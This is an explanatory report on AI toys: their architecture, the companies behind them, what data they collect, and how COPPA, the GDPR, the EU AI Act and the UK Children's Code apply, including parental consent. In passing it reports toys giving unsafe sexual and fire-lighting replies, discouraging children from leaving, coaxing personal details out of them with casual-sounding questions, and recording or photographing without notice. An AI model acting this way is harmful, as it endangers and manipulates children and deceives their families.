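# Safety and Privacy Rules for AI Toys: Data Collection, Parental Consent and Emotional Manipulation

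## How AI toys work and who is responsible for them

An AI toy is a doll, plush animal or small robot that can hold an open-ended conversation with a child. A microphone picks up the child's words, a language model composes a reply, and a speaker plays it in the toy's voice. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is software trained on enormous amounts of writing to generate text. Companies market these toys for children aged roughly 3 to 12, as playmates, tutors or someone to talk to at bedtime. Examples include Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Miko 3, a small robot for ages 5 to 10; and BubblePal, a squeezable bubble from the Shenzhen company Haivivi that clips onto a stuffed animal the child already owns.

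The line between AI toys and other talking gadgets is blurry. California's law on companion chatbots covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over repeated conversations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *SB 867* (2026) that the definition excludes a stand-alone speaker that works as a voice assistant and sustains no such relationship. So the law can cover a plush rabbit but not a smart speaker with much the same electronics.

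Nobody has a firm measure of the AI toy market. Companies sold about 22 million AI toys worldwide in 2025, 10 million of them educational products, according to TechRepublic's *AI Toys Reach Children Before Privacy and Safety Rules Catch Up* (2026). China's industry ministry put the Chinese market at 24.6 billion yuan (about $3.6 billion) in 2024, according to Newsgd's *Shenzhen's toy industry gets an AI makeover*. IT之家's *消息称“AI玩具”赛道火热* (2026) gives 29 billion yuan for 2025 and a forecast of 34.2 billion for 2026, and also reports cooling investment and a problem with returned toys. Both yearly increases are almost exactly 18%, so the figures look more like a projected trend than a count of sales. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* values AI toys at nearly $35 billion. That would be about $1,600 per toy for 22 million toys, so the two figures almost certainly don't cover the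 same products.

Counts of AI toy companies also vary by source. WIRED reported in May 2026, in an article reposted by traeai, that more than 1,500 had registered in China by October 2025. Newsgd gives a figure of 2,450 for late 2025, but it counts firms "related to smart toys", which is probably a broader category. Miko claims to have sold more than 700,000 robots, and Haivivi claims to have sold more than 300,000 units.

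### From written lines to generated ones

Toys have talked for decades, but the most useful comparison for AI toys is Hello Barbie, which Mattel put on sale in 2015 for $74.99. The doll already had most of the parts of an AI toy: a microphone, a Wi-Fi connection, remote servers and a companion app. The child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke into a microphone in its necklace. The doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to servers run by ToyTalk, a San Francisco company, where software turned it into text and picked a suitable answer from lines composed by writers at ToyTalk and Mattel. This took less than a second, according to the Irish Examiner's *Now I have a brain*. Engadget's *Hello Barbie has some career advice for your child* (2015) put the library at 8,000 lines, all recorded by a voice artist. When a child raised something off the script, the software steered the talk back to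 subjects it had lines for. The system could also store a detail from one conversation and bring it up weeks later.

Privacy advocates objected to Hello Barbie, a doll that sent children's voices to a company's servers, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes its withdrawal from sale to such concerns. However, the doll's replies came from a fixed set, so a parent could have read everything it was able to say. At the launch, TechRepublic's *Wi-Fi-enabled 'Hello Barbie' records conversations with kids* pointed readers to more than 260 pages of the doll's dialogue.

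No such document can exist for an AI toy. The model composes each reply as it goes, and the same question can get a different answer an hour later, so a maker or regulator can only test a sample of the toy's behaviour and hope it is representative. Customers are also paying for this ability to compose new replies. Haivivi's founder, Li Yong, who used to develop smart speakers, told Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that children ask things those speakers cannot answer, such as "Does my mom love me?"

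### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a four-year-old asks a plush bear that question. Makers publish little about their systems, so the description below covers the usual design, which varies from toy to toy.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, bought four AI toys for its 2025 safety survey, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), and found that they started recording in quite different ways. With one toy, the child had to hold down a button while speaking. Another responded to a wake word, as Amazon's Alexa does, and kept recording for ten seconds after the speaker stopped. A third was always on, and surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation. These differences affect whose words end up on a server, because a button mostly captures the child who presses it, while an always-on microphone also captures siblings, visitors and parents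 in the next room.

The toy then sends the sound over the internet, generally through the home Wi-Fi, and a speech recognition program turns it into text. Small children's speech is hard to transcribe because they mispronounce words and break off mid-sentence, and transcription errors carry through to the reply. Some newer models process the audio directly, without converting it to text.

Before a child's question reaches the language model, the toy maker's software adds instructions, called a system prompt, that neither the child nor the parent sees. The prompt might tell the model to speak as a cheerful bear named Kumma, use short sentences, avoid violence and sex, and refer worrying questions to a grown-up. The software usually also adds the last few minutes of conversation and some stored facts about the child. This text is a general-purpose model's only indication that it should play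 a bear or that the user is four. It can account for much of the difference between a children's toy and an adult chatbot, and the maker can rewrite it at any time, even after the toy is sold.

The model then generates its answer a fragment at a time, each time choosing among likely continuations of everything it has received. This happens in a data centre, because the large models behind most toys need far more computing power than a plush animal can hold. A filter may check the child's words, the draft reply or both. It is typically a second, smaller program that scores text for categories such as sexual content or self-harm and substitutes a stock line when the score is too high. Filtering adds a delay, and a child will not wait five seconds for a toy to speak. Another program turns the approved text into a synthetic voice, which the toy plays.

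Software often also saves a transcript of the conversation, or extracts a few facts (the child's name, a new baby in the house, a fear of dogs) and stores them in a database for use in the next system prompt. This database is how a toy advertised as remembering its owner does so. It usually sits on a server the maker controls, so throwing the toy away does not delete the data.

Parents use the companion app to connect the toy to Wi-Fi, open an account, enter the child's age and agree to the terms. In some products they can also use it to read transcripts or switch features off. On Miko 3, a parent can disable the chatbot altogether. The maker may also collect subscription fees through the app. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that rates media for families, found toys with subscriptions, some of which cap free use at 30 hours a month.

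The toy itself often does little more than detect the trigger, record sound and play it back. Nearly all the processing between recording and playing a reply runs on remote servers, so most AI toys cannot converse when the connection drops.

### The companies behind one toy

Those servers belong to several companies. The toy maker sells the product under its brand and usually runs the app. It may buy much of the technology from a software platform, which supplies ready-made connections between a toy's hardware, its app and one or more language models. One such platform is Tuya Smart, which serves makers of AI hardware and which Xinhua's *AI, IP unlock new value in China's trendy toy market shift* (2026) calls a leading AI cloud platform provider. The model supplier runs the language model, and a cloud host rents out the machines that store accounts and recordings. An online marketplace offers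 the toy to parents.

Haivivi, the maker of BubblePal, has its headquarters in Shenzhen, and factories in four cities of Guangdong Province make its hardware and plush toys. In China, BubblePal uses models from DeepSeek and from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, along with models specialised for children. Abroad it can work with ChatGPT, so children in different countries can talk to different systems through the same toy. TechRepublic points out that the toy, the cloud provider and the model may each fall under a different country's law. Parents have little chance of tracking where their child's words go. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Newsweek that a conversation probably goes to the toy maker and the AI company, and possibly to others after them (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*).

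The best-known test of who is responsible for an AI toy's behavior is FoloToy's Kumma bear. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025 for breaking its policies, after PIRG reported that the bear had explained how to light matches and discussed sex at length. OpenAI does not let children under 13 use ChatGPT themselves, but three of the four toys PIRG tested ran on some version of its technology. Mattel, which announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, has said the first resulting products will not be for children under 13.

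Cutting off FoloToy showed that a model supplier can act when it learns of a problem, but it may not learn of one. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that PIRG later signed up as a developer with five suppliers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a simulated teddy-bear chatbot on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. A supplier that doesn't ask how its model will be used may not know that it is in a toy.

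Marketplaces now do some of the checking. Amazon removed a number of children's AI toys in late 2026, including products from Miko and Curio, and requires brands to get its approval before selling more. Giella reports that Walmart blocks AI toys that fail its certification requirements, and that eBay, which campaigners had also asked to act, had not followed Amazon by early December. Sales bans due to take effect in California and New York in early 2027 give retailers a reason to be careful.

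There is a good argument for holding the toy maker responsible for nearly everything. It picks the model, writes the instructions and decides what to store, and it is the one company in the chain that certainly knows the user is a child. But it may understand the technology least. Yang Kun, co-founder of the Shenzhen toy maker Dr. LookAI, told Xinhua that conventional manufacturers are good at characters, design and distribution but face high barriers to turning advanced AI into a stable product. A small maker cannot inspect the model it rents, and the supplier can change that model without consulting anyone. A parent or regulator may struggle to reach the maker at all if it is a young company on another continent. Outsiders also cannot easily assign blame because, as Cross complained in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, they know practically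 nothing about how companies test the toys or which guardrails they use.

### The main worries and the main laws

Critics of AI toys have three main worries. The first is that a toy can record a child's voice, face, habits and secrets and pass them to companies the family has never heard of. The second is that it may give unsuitable replies, as Kumma did. The third is emotional influence, since a toy that poses as a friend may encourage a child to stay longer, share more or rely on it instead of people. Murray and colleagues found that two of the four toys they tested sometimes discouraged testers from leaving. One parent, explaining the appeal of these toys, wrote online that they did not always have time for their child and hoped for something that listens and responds. It is hard to offer that without also making it easy for the child to become attached.

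Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules for other purposes. In the United States, the main law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA. It requires online services aimed at children under 13, including internet-connected toys, to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces it, and state attorneys general can also sue. In 2025 the Commission tightened the rules on sharing children's data and extended them to biometric identifiers such as voiceprints. COPPA covers children's information but not what a toy may tell a child, and TechRepublic cautions that it is not a full safety standard for AI companions.

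The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and protects everyone's personal data, with extra protection for children's. A company needs a legal ground for each use of data. If an online service relies on consent as that ground, a parent must consent for any child below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. National data protection authorities enforce the regulation and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The UK has kept an amended version, enforced by its own regulator. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires a parent's consent for children under 14, and the Cyberspace Administration of China leads enforcement.

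The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices outright, including exploiting age-related vulnerabilities to distort a person's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban addresses concerns about emotional influence more directly than any of the privacy laws, though "significant harm" is a demanding test. National authorities enforce the Act for most AI products, while the European Commission supervises the suppliers of general-purpose models.

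Toy-safety law mostly concerns the physical object. US rules limit lead in children's toys to 100 parts per million and restrict small parts that could choke a toddler. The EU's Toy Safety Directive of 2009, which a newer regulation is due to replace, makes the manufacturer responsible for assessing a toy's hazards before sale, and national market surveillance authorities check the results. The US enforcer, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, cannot automatically order a recall, and Murray and colleagues note that virtually all toy recalls are voluntary.

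## What toys record, and the rules on voice, face and emotional data

A five-year-old tells her toy at bedtime, "I'm scared when Daddy shouts." The companies behind the toy can turn that sentence into as many as six records. The first two are the audio file and the transcript. If the toy can tell children apart, the maker's software may also match the audio against a voiceprint, a set of numbers describing what is distinctive about her voice. It may label her mood "afraid" based on her words or a tremor in her voice. A memory system may keep a short note for later conversations, such as "frightened when father shouts". The companion app may send a summary of the chat to whichever parent set up the toy, possibly her father.

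Not every toy makes all six. Makers tell parents a fair amount about the audio and very little about the mood label.

### What the makers say they collect

Miko, the Mumbai company behind the Miko 3 robot, lists the data it collects in its *Privacy policy* (2026). The list includes a child's name, date of birth, interests, voice recordings, photos and, optionally, gender. It also includes IP addresses, device identifiers, game scores and progress, and a map of the space the robot moves around in. Parents supply some of this at set-up. The robot can ask the child for other details, such as age and preferences, or the software can infer them from the conversation.

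Developers can easily automate asking children for personal details. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a research design for a companion that runs on small local hardware. One of its published prompts covers a first meeting with a child. The model receives the transcript so far and the name of a missing profile item. If the child has not already mentioned that item, the model must ask for it outright in its next reply, and the prompt suggests a casual "by the way", which makes the question sound like small talk. An academic study found similar behavior in a toy on sale, Curio's Grok, a plush rocket unrelated to the chatbot of the same name. According to the summary in OwnYourAI's *AI-powered smart toys*, the toy asked the child for a name, interests and a tour of the home, with no clear sign that the child could decline.

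Makers describe similar limits on keeping audio. Miko and Curio say they delete voice commands once software has transcribed them. Bondu, which makes another AI toy, says in its *Privacy Policy* that outside providers process recordings in real time and do not keep them. FoloToy's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect days after OpenAI suspended the company, allows recordings to be kept for up to 24 hours.

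The companies differ far more in how long they keep transcripts. Transcripts matter more for a sentence like the girl's, because nearly everything sensitive about it survives in the text. FoloToy deletes transcripts within 24 hours unless it needs them temporarily for safety analysis. Curio keeps them for 90 days for quality and safety review, or less if a parent asks for them to be deleted. Bondu reserves the right to retain them. Miko keeps them for as long as the account exists.

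The claim that a toy stores no recordings can be roughly true and still mislead a parent. Miko's marketing states that no voice recordings are stored and that "temporary interaction data" is purged automatically. Under its policy, however, Miko keeps transcripts, and audio created during some games, until the user deletes them or the account is deleted. Miko's statement that it saves transcripts "without Personal Data" seems inconsistent with the rest of the policy, under which it uses transcripts for progress reports to parents and deletes them along with the account. Both require some link between the transcript and the family. Removing the girl's name would also leave the sentence about her father in the transcript.

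Miko's policy is also unclear about faces and voiceprints. In the retention schedule, the company says that face training and wake-word training happen entirely on the robot and that the data never leaves it. Elsewhere it says that it may store biometric data for up to three years after the last use, and that parents can delete this data "from our systems". Both statements could be true if they refer to different data, but a parent cannot tell whether they do.

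FoloToy collects less, but it sends the child's nickname, general age and "other necessary personalization details" to model suppliers, which may include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Parents can also enter the names of family members. Futurism reported that under Curio's policy, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and a parental verification service may collect or keep children's information. The 90-day limit Curio advertises covers only its own practice, so a parent would have to look up each of the other companies separately.

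### What testers found

Outsiders have no access to a toy maker's servers, so they cannot confirm that the company deletes data as promised. They can observe when a toy records and how much data it sends, and these observations are less reassuring than the companies' policies.

In its 2026 tests of seven toys, the US PIRG Education Fund found that Curio's Grok and the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the Ropet toy also photographed a researcher unexpectedly, even in "Minor Mode", a setting that Ropet says stops the toy taking new photos.

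In the study of Grok, researchers ran the toy through a hotspot they controlled. It sent about 32.4 kilobytes a second, or 117 megabytes an hour, for as long as it was on, whether or not anyone was speaking to it. That is almost exactly the rate of uncompressed speech at a common quality (16,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample), which needs 32 kilobytes a second. The toy encrypted the traffic, so the researchers inferred from its rate and pattern that it was audio.

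Sending audio continuously doesn't necessarily mean storing all of it, because Curio's servers might discard everything except speech aimed at the toy. But if they transcribe whatever arrives, the father's shouting and the argument that caused it could end up in a transcript kept for 90 days. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) raises the same concern about visiting children, whose parents never consented.

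Companion apps can also collect data. In June 2026 the security news site Cybernews examined ten Android apps for children's robots, including those for Miko and the robot dog Loona. TechRadar's *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* reports that all ten requested access to precise location, six to the microphone and five to the camera. Half of all the permissions the apps declared were ones Android labels "dangerous", meaning they expose private data or sensitive functions. Seven apps contained third-party trackers.

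These numbers may overstate the risk. Android has long tied Bluetooth scanning to location permission, so an app may ask for location only because it must find a nearby robot. Most of the trackers handled crash reports and analytics, and several of the products, such as LEGO's SPIKE and Sphero, are coding kits, not talking companions. It is more concerning that two apps had advertising and profiling trackers, and that Loona's also had a location tracker. Miko says in its policy that it puts no advertising trackers on the robot and does not link those in its app or website to a child's profile.

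In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robot toys. Apitor's Android app required location access, and the Commission alleged that third-party code in the app then collected children's locations without parental consent.

Even toys with no microphone can record a child's habits. Isabel Wagner's group at the University of Basel studied twelve smart toys, including the Toniebox, an audio player that children operate by placing a figurine on top. *How smart toys spy on kids* reports that the box logs when a child activates it, with which figurine, and where the child stops or rewinds, then sends the log to the manufacturer. An AI toy can add the child's words to such a log.

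### How COPPA and the GDPR treat the six records

The table assumes that the toy maker stores everything under the family's account, as most toys with a companion app would.

| Record | COPPA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Audio file | Personal information, because it contains a child's voice | Personal data |
| Transcript | Personal information, through its link to the account | Personal data about the girl and her father |
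| Voiceprint | Personal information, as a biometric identifier | Biometric data, with special protection if the company uses it to identify her |
| Mood label | Personal information, but only through its link to the account | Personal data; also health data if it amounts to a judgement on her mental health |
| Stored memory | Same as the transcript | Personal data about the girl and her father |
| Parent summary | Same as the transcript | Personal data; sending it is a further use that the company must justify |

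The COPPA rule lists the kinds of information it protects, and since 2013 the list has included any audio file containing a child's voice. Under a narrow exception, a company does not need a parent's consent for a recording if it collects the audio only to answer the child's request, uses it for nothing else and deletes it immediately afterwards. The exception suits voice search better than AI toys, because it does not apply when the company collects other personal information along with the voice, as it does when a toy learns the child's name.

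Text by itself is not on the list, but a catch-all clause covers the transcript. The clause applies to information about a child or the child's parents that a company collects online from the child and combines with a listed identifier, such as a name or a device number. The girl's remark about her father therefore qualifies as information about both her and a parent.

The Federal Trade Commission finished amending the rule in January 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now covers biometric identifiers that software can use to recognise a person automatically or semi-automatically, such as fingerprints, voiceprints, facial templates and gait patterns. Curio tells its customers that a toy able to recognise which child is speaking now needs a parent's consent.

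The Commission's draft would also have covered data "derived from" voice, gait or facial data, but the Commission dropped the phrase after commenters objected that it would include data that could not identify anyone. The objection has some force, because a toy that measures how loudly a child speaks in order to adjust its own volume derives data from a voice without identifying the child. But the change also excluded mood labels. A fear score computed from pitch and tremor identifies nobody, so it is not a biometric identifier. The Commission also declined to list inferred data, reasoning that Congress wrote COPPA to cover information collected from a child. It accepted, however, that an inference could fall under the catch-all clause once a company combined it with listed information.

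In practice, COPPA usually covers the mood label, because toys store nearly everything under an account. It gives the family notice, parental consent, a right to deletion and a limit on how long the data is kept. It does not address whether anyone should be scoring a five-year-old's fear.

The amended rule made the storage limit much more concrete. A company may keep a child's information only as long as it reasonably needs it for the specific purpose of collection, and never indefinitely. It must also publish a written retention policy stating why it collects the information, the business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it. Miko revised its policy on 30 March 2026, about three weeks before the deadline, and its retention schedule has columns for these three items.

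A schedule can meet the form of the rule and still leave a parent unsure when data will be deleted. Miko deletes a child's profile 24 months after the account "becomes Inactive", and it defines an inactive account as one with no login for 24 months. Read literally, this means deletion comes four years after the last login. However, Miko also promises to email the parent 30 days before the inactivity period ends to warn of deletion, which makes more sense if deletion comes after two years. The girl would be seven after two years and nine after four. The schedule has no row for emotional states.

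FoloToy sets short, clear limits for audio and transcripts, but it keeps the child's name and birthday "until parent deletes". If a parent forgets about the app, FoloToy in effect stores those details indefinitely, which the amended rule forbids. Curio advises parents to avoid toys whose makers promise only to keep data as needed, and open-ended terms like FoloToy's deserve the same suspicion.

The office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Miko in a letter why it keeps biometric data for as long as three years. The limit most likely comes from Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to destroy biometric data once they have fulfilled the purpose of collecting it, or within three years of the person's last interaction, whichever comes first. Miko's promise not to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit" from such data also follows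 the statute closely. If so, Miko has adopted the three-year maximum but left out the requirement to destroy data sooner once it has served its purpose. A voiceprint used only to log a child in, for example, has no obvious use two years after the child stopped playing.

The Commission had already acted against indefinite storage under the older, vaguer rule. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. Amazon said keeping recordings helped it improve speech recognition and let parents review them, and toy makers now make a similar argument.

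COPPA lists the types of personal information it covers, whereas the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice has read this definition broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments count if they relate to the person. A computer's guess that a child is afraid easily fits that reasoning, whether or not the guess is right. The father also has rights over the record, since it is about him too.

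Under data minimisation, the toy maker may process only data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep that data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires. It must also build these limits into the product's default settings and be able to show that it has done so. The limits depend on the purpose rather than on a fixed list. A company whose stated purpose is "answering the child" can justify processing a few seconds of audio, but "improving the experience" is hardly specific enough to count as a purpose.

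The GDPR applies stricter rules to biometric data when a company uses it to identify someone. It defines biometric data as the product of specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. Companies may not process such data to identify a person unless an exception applies, and for a toy the realistic exception is explicit consent. An ordinary photo or recording does not trigger the ban. Lawmakers were concerned about identification because people cannot change their face or voice after a leak, and companies can use either to link records that would otherwise stay separate. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied the same distinction in its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants. A company needs only an ordinary legal ground to recognise what someone says,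 but must meet the stricter rule to recognise who is speaking.

The law therefore protects the girl's voiceprint more than the sentence she says at bedtime, though many parents would probably want the sentence protected more.

### The gap around emotion

Toy makers appear to want emotional data. The biometrics paragraph of Miko's policy says the company may collect a user's "face, voice and emotional states" to help the user log in securely and have a better experience. Only the second purpose could apply to emotional states. The Blackburn letter asked Miko what data the phrase refers to and how the company uses it. Emotional states do not appear in the policy's separate list of what Miko collects from children. Other sellers advertise the feature. Daily Voice reports that in November 2026 campaigners found Amazon listings for toys that would track a child's emotional growth.

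COPPA treats the mood label like any other information in the child's account. The GDPR also covers it, and would protect it more strongly if it counted as data about mental health. A single label of "afraid" on one evening probably would not count. A chart of a child's anxiety over six months, sent to a parent as a sign of wellbeing, might, but the toy's maker has an incentive to describe it as something else.

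The EU's AI Act addresses emotion inference more directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers cited the imbalance of power in those settings and doubts that software can read emotions reliably. Both concerns apply at least as well to a child alone with a toy, but the ban doesn't cover homes, so the same toy could break EU law in a classroom but comply with it at home.

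The Act counts a system as emotion recognition only if it infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face or the sound of a voice. The data need not be capable of identifying the person, so on this point the Act is wider than the GDPR. But the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban exclude inference from written text. Software that records the girl as "afraid" because of the tremor in her voice is therefore an emotion recognition system, while software that records the same label because the word "scared" appears in her transcript is not. Since most AI toys turn speech into text anyway, a maker can get much of the same information without using the regulated method.

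Since August 2026, the Act has required anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system outside schools and workplaces to inform the people exposed to it. Parents owe their children no such notice, because the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The toy maker is the more plausible deployer because it runs the software on its own servers, though the drafters seem to have had shops and employers in mind. It is also unclear what informing a four-year-old would achieve. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings testing and documentation duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these until as late as December 2027.

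### The UK Children's Code

Britain has the most specific rules on this subject. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, wrote the Children's Code for online services that children are likely to use. The code is statutory, and the ICO has expected companies to follow it since September 2021. Breaking it is not in itself an offence, but the ICO and the courts must take it into account when they apply data protection law.

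One of the fifteen standards in the ICO's Children's Code covers connected toys and devices. The ICO expects makers to explain how a toy uses personal data, both at the point of purchase and during set-up, and to plan for users of different ages sharing it. Makers should also avoid passive collection. A toy should make it obvious when it is recording, for example with a light, and families should be able to switch off its listening mode and use it as an ordinary toy. A toy rocket that streams sound to a server whenever it is on would struggle to meet that standard, as would a robot pet that takes photos in a mode meant to prevent them.

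The Code's minimisation standard is tighter than the general principle in the GDPR. A service may collect only the data it needs for the parts of the service in which a child is "actively and knowingly engaged", and it should give children separate choices over which parts to turn on. The girl is knowingly engaged in a conversation, but not in a voice-recognition feature or a monthly report on her moods. Profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, must be off by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for it to be on, taking account of the child's best interests. A mood tracker is profiling, and so is a memory system that builds up a picture of a child's fears.

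In October 2022 the ICO's deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, warned companies that the regulator had yet to see any emotion-analysis technology that met the requirements of data protection law. The ICO issued draft guidance on internet-connected consumer products in June 2025. In the same month Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which creates a legal duty in the UK to consider children's particular needs when designing online services, and the ICO put the Children's Code under review as a result. As with the other rules here, the Code's weakness is that a small company selling through a marketplace from another continent may never have heard of it.

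### Do the toys need this data?

Makers defend data collection by arguing that it makes toys better for children. Curio argues that personalisation enhances learning and keeps the experience smooth. This argument has some merit, since a toy that doesn't remember a child from one day to the next is a poor companion, and a story written for a ten-year-old is useless to a four-year-old. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), a study of how children make sense of AI toys, used illustrated scenarios, including one in which a toy is asked to retell a story and tells a different version, which a child would reasonably find annoying.

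But the defence covers several functions that need different data. Answering a question takes a few seconds of audio and the last few minutes of conversation. Speaking at the right level takes an age band, not a date of birth. Retelling a story requires saving the story, which the toy composed, and almost nothing about the child. Telling siblings apart is the strongest reason to collect a voiceprint, but a parent could pick a profile in the app instead. Miko's own schedule also describes face and wake-word training that stays on the device.

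FoloToy says in its policy that it personalises its toys with a nickname, an age and a few other details, and keeps no long-term chat history. If that is accurate, a maker can sell a personalised AI toy without storing months of a child's conversation. Other toys may need more data. A toy that teaches reading, for instance, has to know which words a child got wrong last week, but it can keep a list of those words rather than a transcript.

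Long memory also creates a risk that makers rarely mention. In another scenario from *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, a girl tells a toy a secret, and the toy later brings it up in front of her family, cheerfully asking at breakfast whether Daddy is still shouting, which could make things worse for her. The scenario is fictional and meant to prompt discussion, but a toy could easily do this if it stores what children say and feeds it into later prompts.

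The evidence for benefits is limited. TechRepublic reports that a University of Cambridge review found only seven qualifying studies of generative AI toys and children under five, far too few to show that a toy teaches better because it remembers more.

Safety is a stronger reason to keep transcripts than personalisation. A maker that deletes everything within a day may never find out that its toy gave a frightened child a bad answer. FoloToy deletes transcripts that quickly and does not let parents see them either. Curio keeps them for 90 days, which leaves time to investigate a complaint. But a company could keep only the conversations its filters flag and delete the rest.

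Mood labels are the hardest stored data to justify. The model already receives the girl's words when it composes a reply, so it can answer gently without anyone recording that she was afraid.

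## Parental consent, and where it breaks down

COPPA lets a toy maker collect almost anything discussed so far, including mood labels, if a parent agrees first. The protection therefore depends on how carefully the adult considers the request, and that adult may be setting up a toy bear on a birthday morning while the child waits.

### Which toys need consent, and what parents must be told

The duty to get parental consent applies to online services "directed to children" under 13, and to any other service that actually knows it is collecting a child's personal information. The eCFR's current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* lists what the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers when deciding whether a service is directed to children. These factors include its subject matter, characters, music, language, advertising, marketing plans and user reviews, and the age of people who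 use similar services. A talking bear sold for ages three and up is clearly directed to children.

An age label does not decide whether COPPA treats a toy as directed to children. A doll labeled "13+", the age Mattel plans for its first OpenAI products, could still count if its reviews came from parents of seven-year-olds. A service that attracts children without mainly targeting them, such as a desktop robot for hobbyists, may ask each user's age in a neutral way and apply COPPA only to those under 13. A plush rabbit would be hard to place in that group because it looks like a toy made mainly for children.

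Before the toy collects anything, the maker must make reasonable efforts to send a notice directly to a parent. It must also post a privacy policy on a website, but that does not replace the direct notice. In the notice, the maker must state what information it intends to collect from the child, how it will use that information, and which third parties (or kinds of third party) will receive it and why. The notice must not be confusing or contradictory, and Miko's two accounts of where biometric data goes may not meet that standard.

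A material change to any of these practices requires new notice and consent. That could matter a good deal for AI toys, because makers can switch language models without changing the toy itself. If the new supplier keeps transcripts and the old one did not, the maker should have to notify the parent and ask for consent again.

### Proving that the person agreeing is a parent

COPPA requires companies to use a method that can reasonably be expected, with current technology, to establish that the consenting adult is the child's parent or guardian, but it does not require certainty. The rule lists nine acceptable methods, which the table groups together.

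| Method | What the parent does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Uses a card or payment system that alerts the account holder to each transaction | Any adult with a card passes |
| ID with face match | Submits photo ID and a selfie, which software compares and trained staff confirm | It proves who the adult is, not whose parent they are |
| ID check | Gives a government ID, which the company checks against a database | The same |
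| Knowledge questions | Answers multiple-choice questions too hard for a 12-year-old in the household | An older sibling or a relative might know the answers |
| Text or email plus a second step | Agrees by message, then receives a confirming message, letter or call | A child holding the phone could answer |
| Signed form, phone call or video call | Returns a form or speaks to trained staff | Slow for the parent, costly for a small company |

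At best, these methods show that an adult agreed, not that the adult is the child's parent. Proving parenthood would require something like a birth certificate, which few parents would want a toy company to hold.

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) explains why the agency adjusted several methods of obtaining parental consent that year. Companies using the card method previously had to charge the parent's card, though they could refund the money. The FTC dropped that requirement because it expected more parents to use a card if nothing was charged. One of the industry programmes that certify COPPA compliance had told the FTC that at most 11% of parents choose the card method when companies offer it with a refund. The same programme called the change a step backwards, arguing that parents have less reason to notice a transaction with no charge.

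The FTC also added the text message method, but it refused to accept a single reply as proof of consent because the child may have supplied the number and sent the reply. The required second step makes this harder but not impossible. For that reason, a company may use text or email only if it does not "disclose" children's information, which in COPPA means releasing it to outsiders who do not help run the service.

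### Separate consent for sharing and AI training

Whether a toy maker discloses a child's information under the rule depends on what its suppliers do with it. A cloud host, speech recogniser or model supplier that helps run the service, and uses the information for nothing else, is not a third party. If it keeps the transcripts to improve its own products, it becomes one. The contract between maker and supplier, which parents never see, therefore determines whether the maker may verify parents by text message and whether it must ask them separately for consent to disclosure.

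The main change of 2025 is that companies must get separate verifiable parental consent to share a child's information, unless the sharing is "integral" to the service. Parents could already agree to collection without agreeing to sharing, but companies did not have to ask for the two consents separately. The FTC treats sharing as integral when it is necessary to provide the product the consumer is asking for. Sending a child's question to the model that composes the answer therefore needs no separate consent, but sharing information in exchange for payment, for advertising or to train AI does.

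The FTC said little about AI training beyond applying the test, but the reasoning is easy to follow. A toy bear can answer a child's question whether or not anyone later uses that question to train a model. A supplier might reply that training on small children's speech would improve the toy, since speech recognition struggles with them partly because developers have few recordings of their speech. That may well be true, and it is a fair argument to put to a parent, but it concerns a future product, and the toy the family bought works without the training.

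The protection covers only sharing with third parties. A toy maker that trains its own model on children's conversations needs only ordinary consent, based on a notice that mentions the training. Parents must then accept the training or do without the toy, unless the maker chooses to offer another option.

Some companies told the FTC that the new requirement was redundant and would cause "consent fatigue", in which people faced with too many requests agree to all of them. Children's advocates wanted companies to ask at a different time or place from the main consent, so that parents would notice. The FTC lets a company ask during set-up or later, when the child first tries a feature that involves sharing. Either way, the parent must take a distinct action to agree, and consent does not count if the design tricked them into it.

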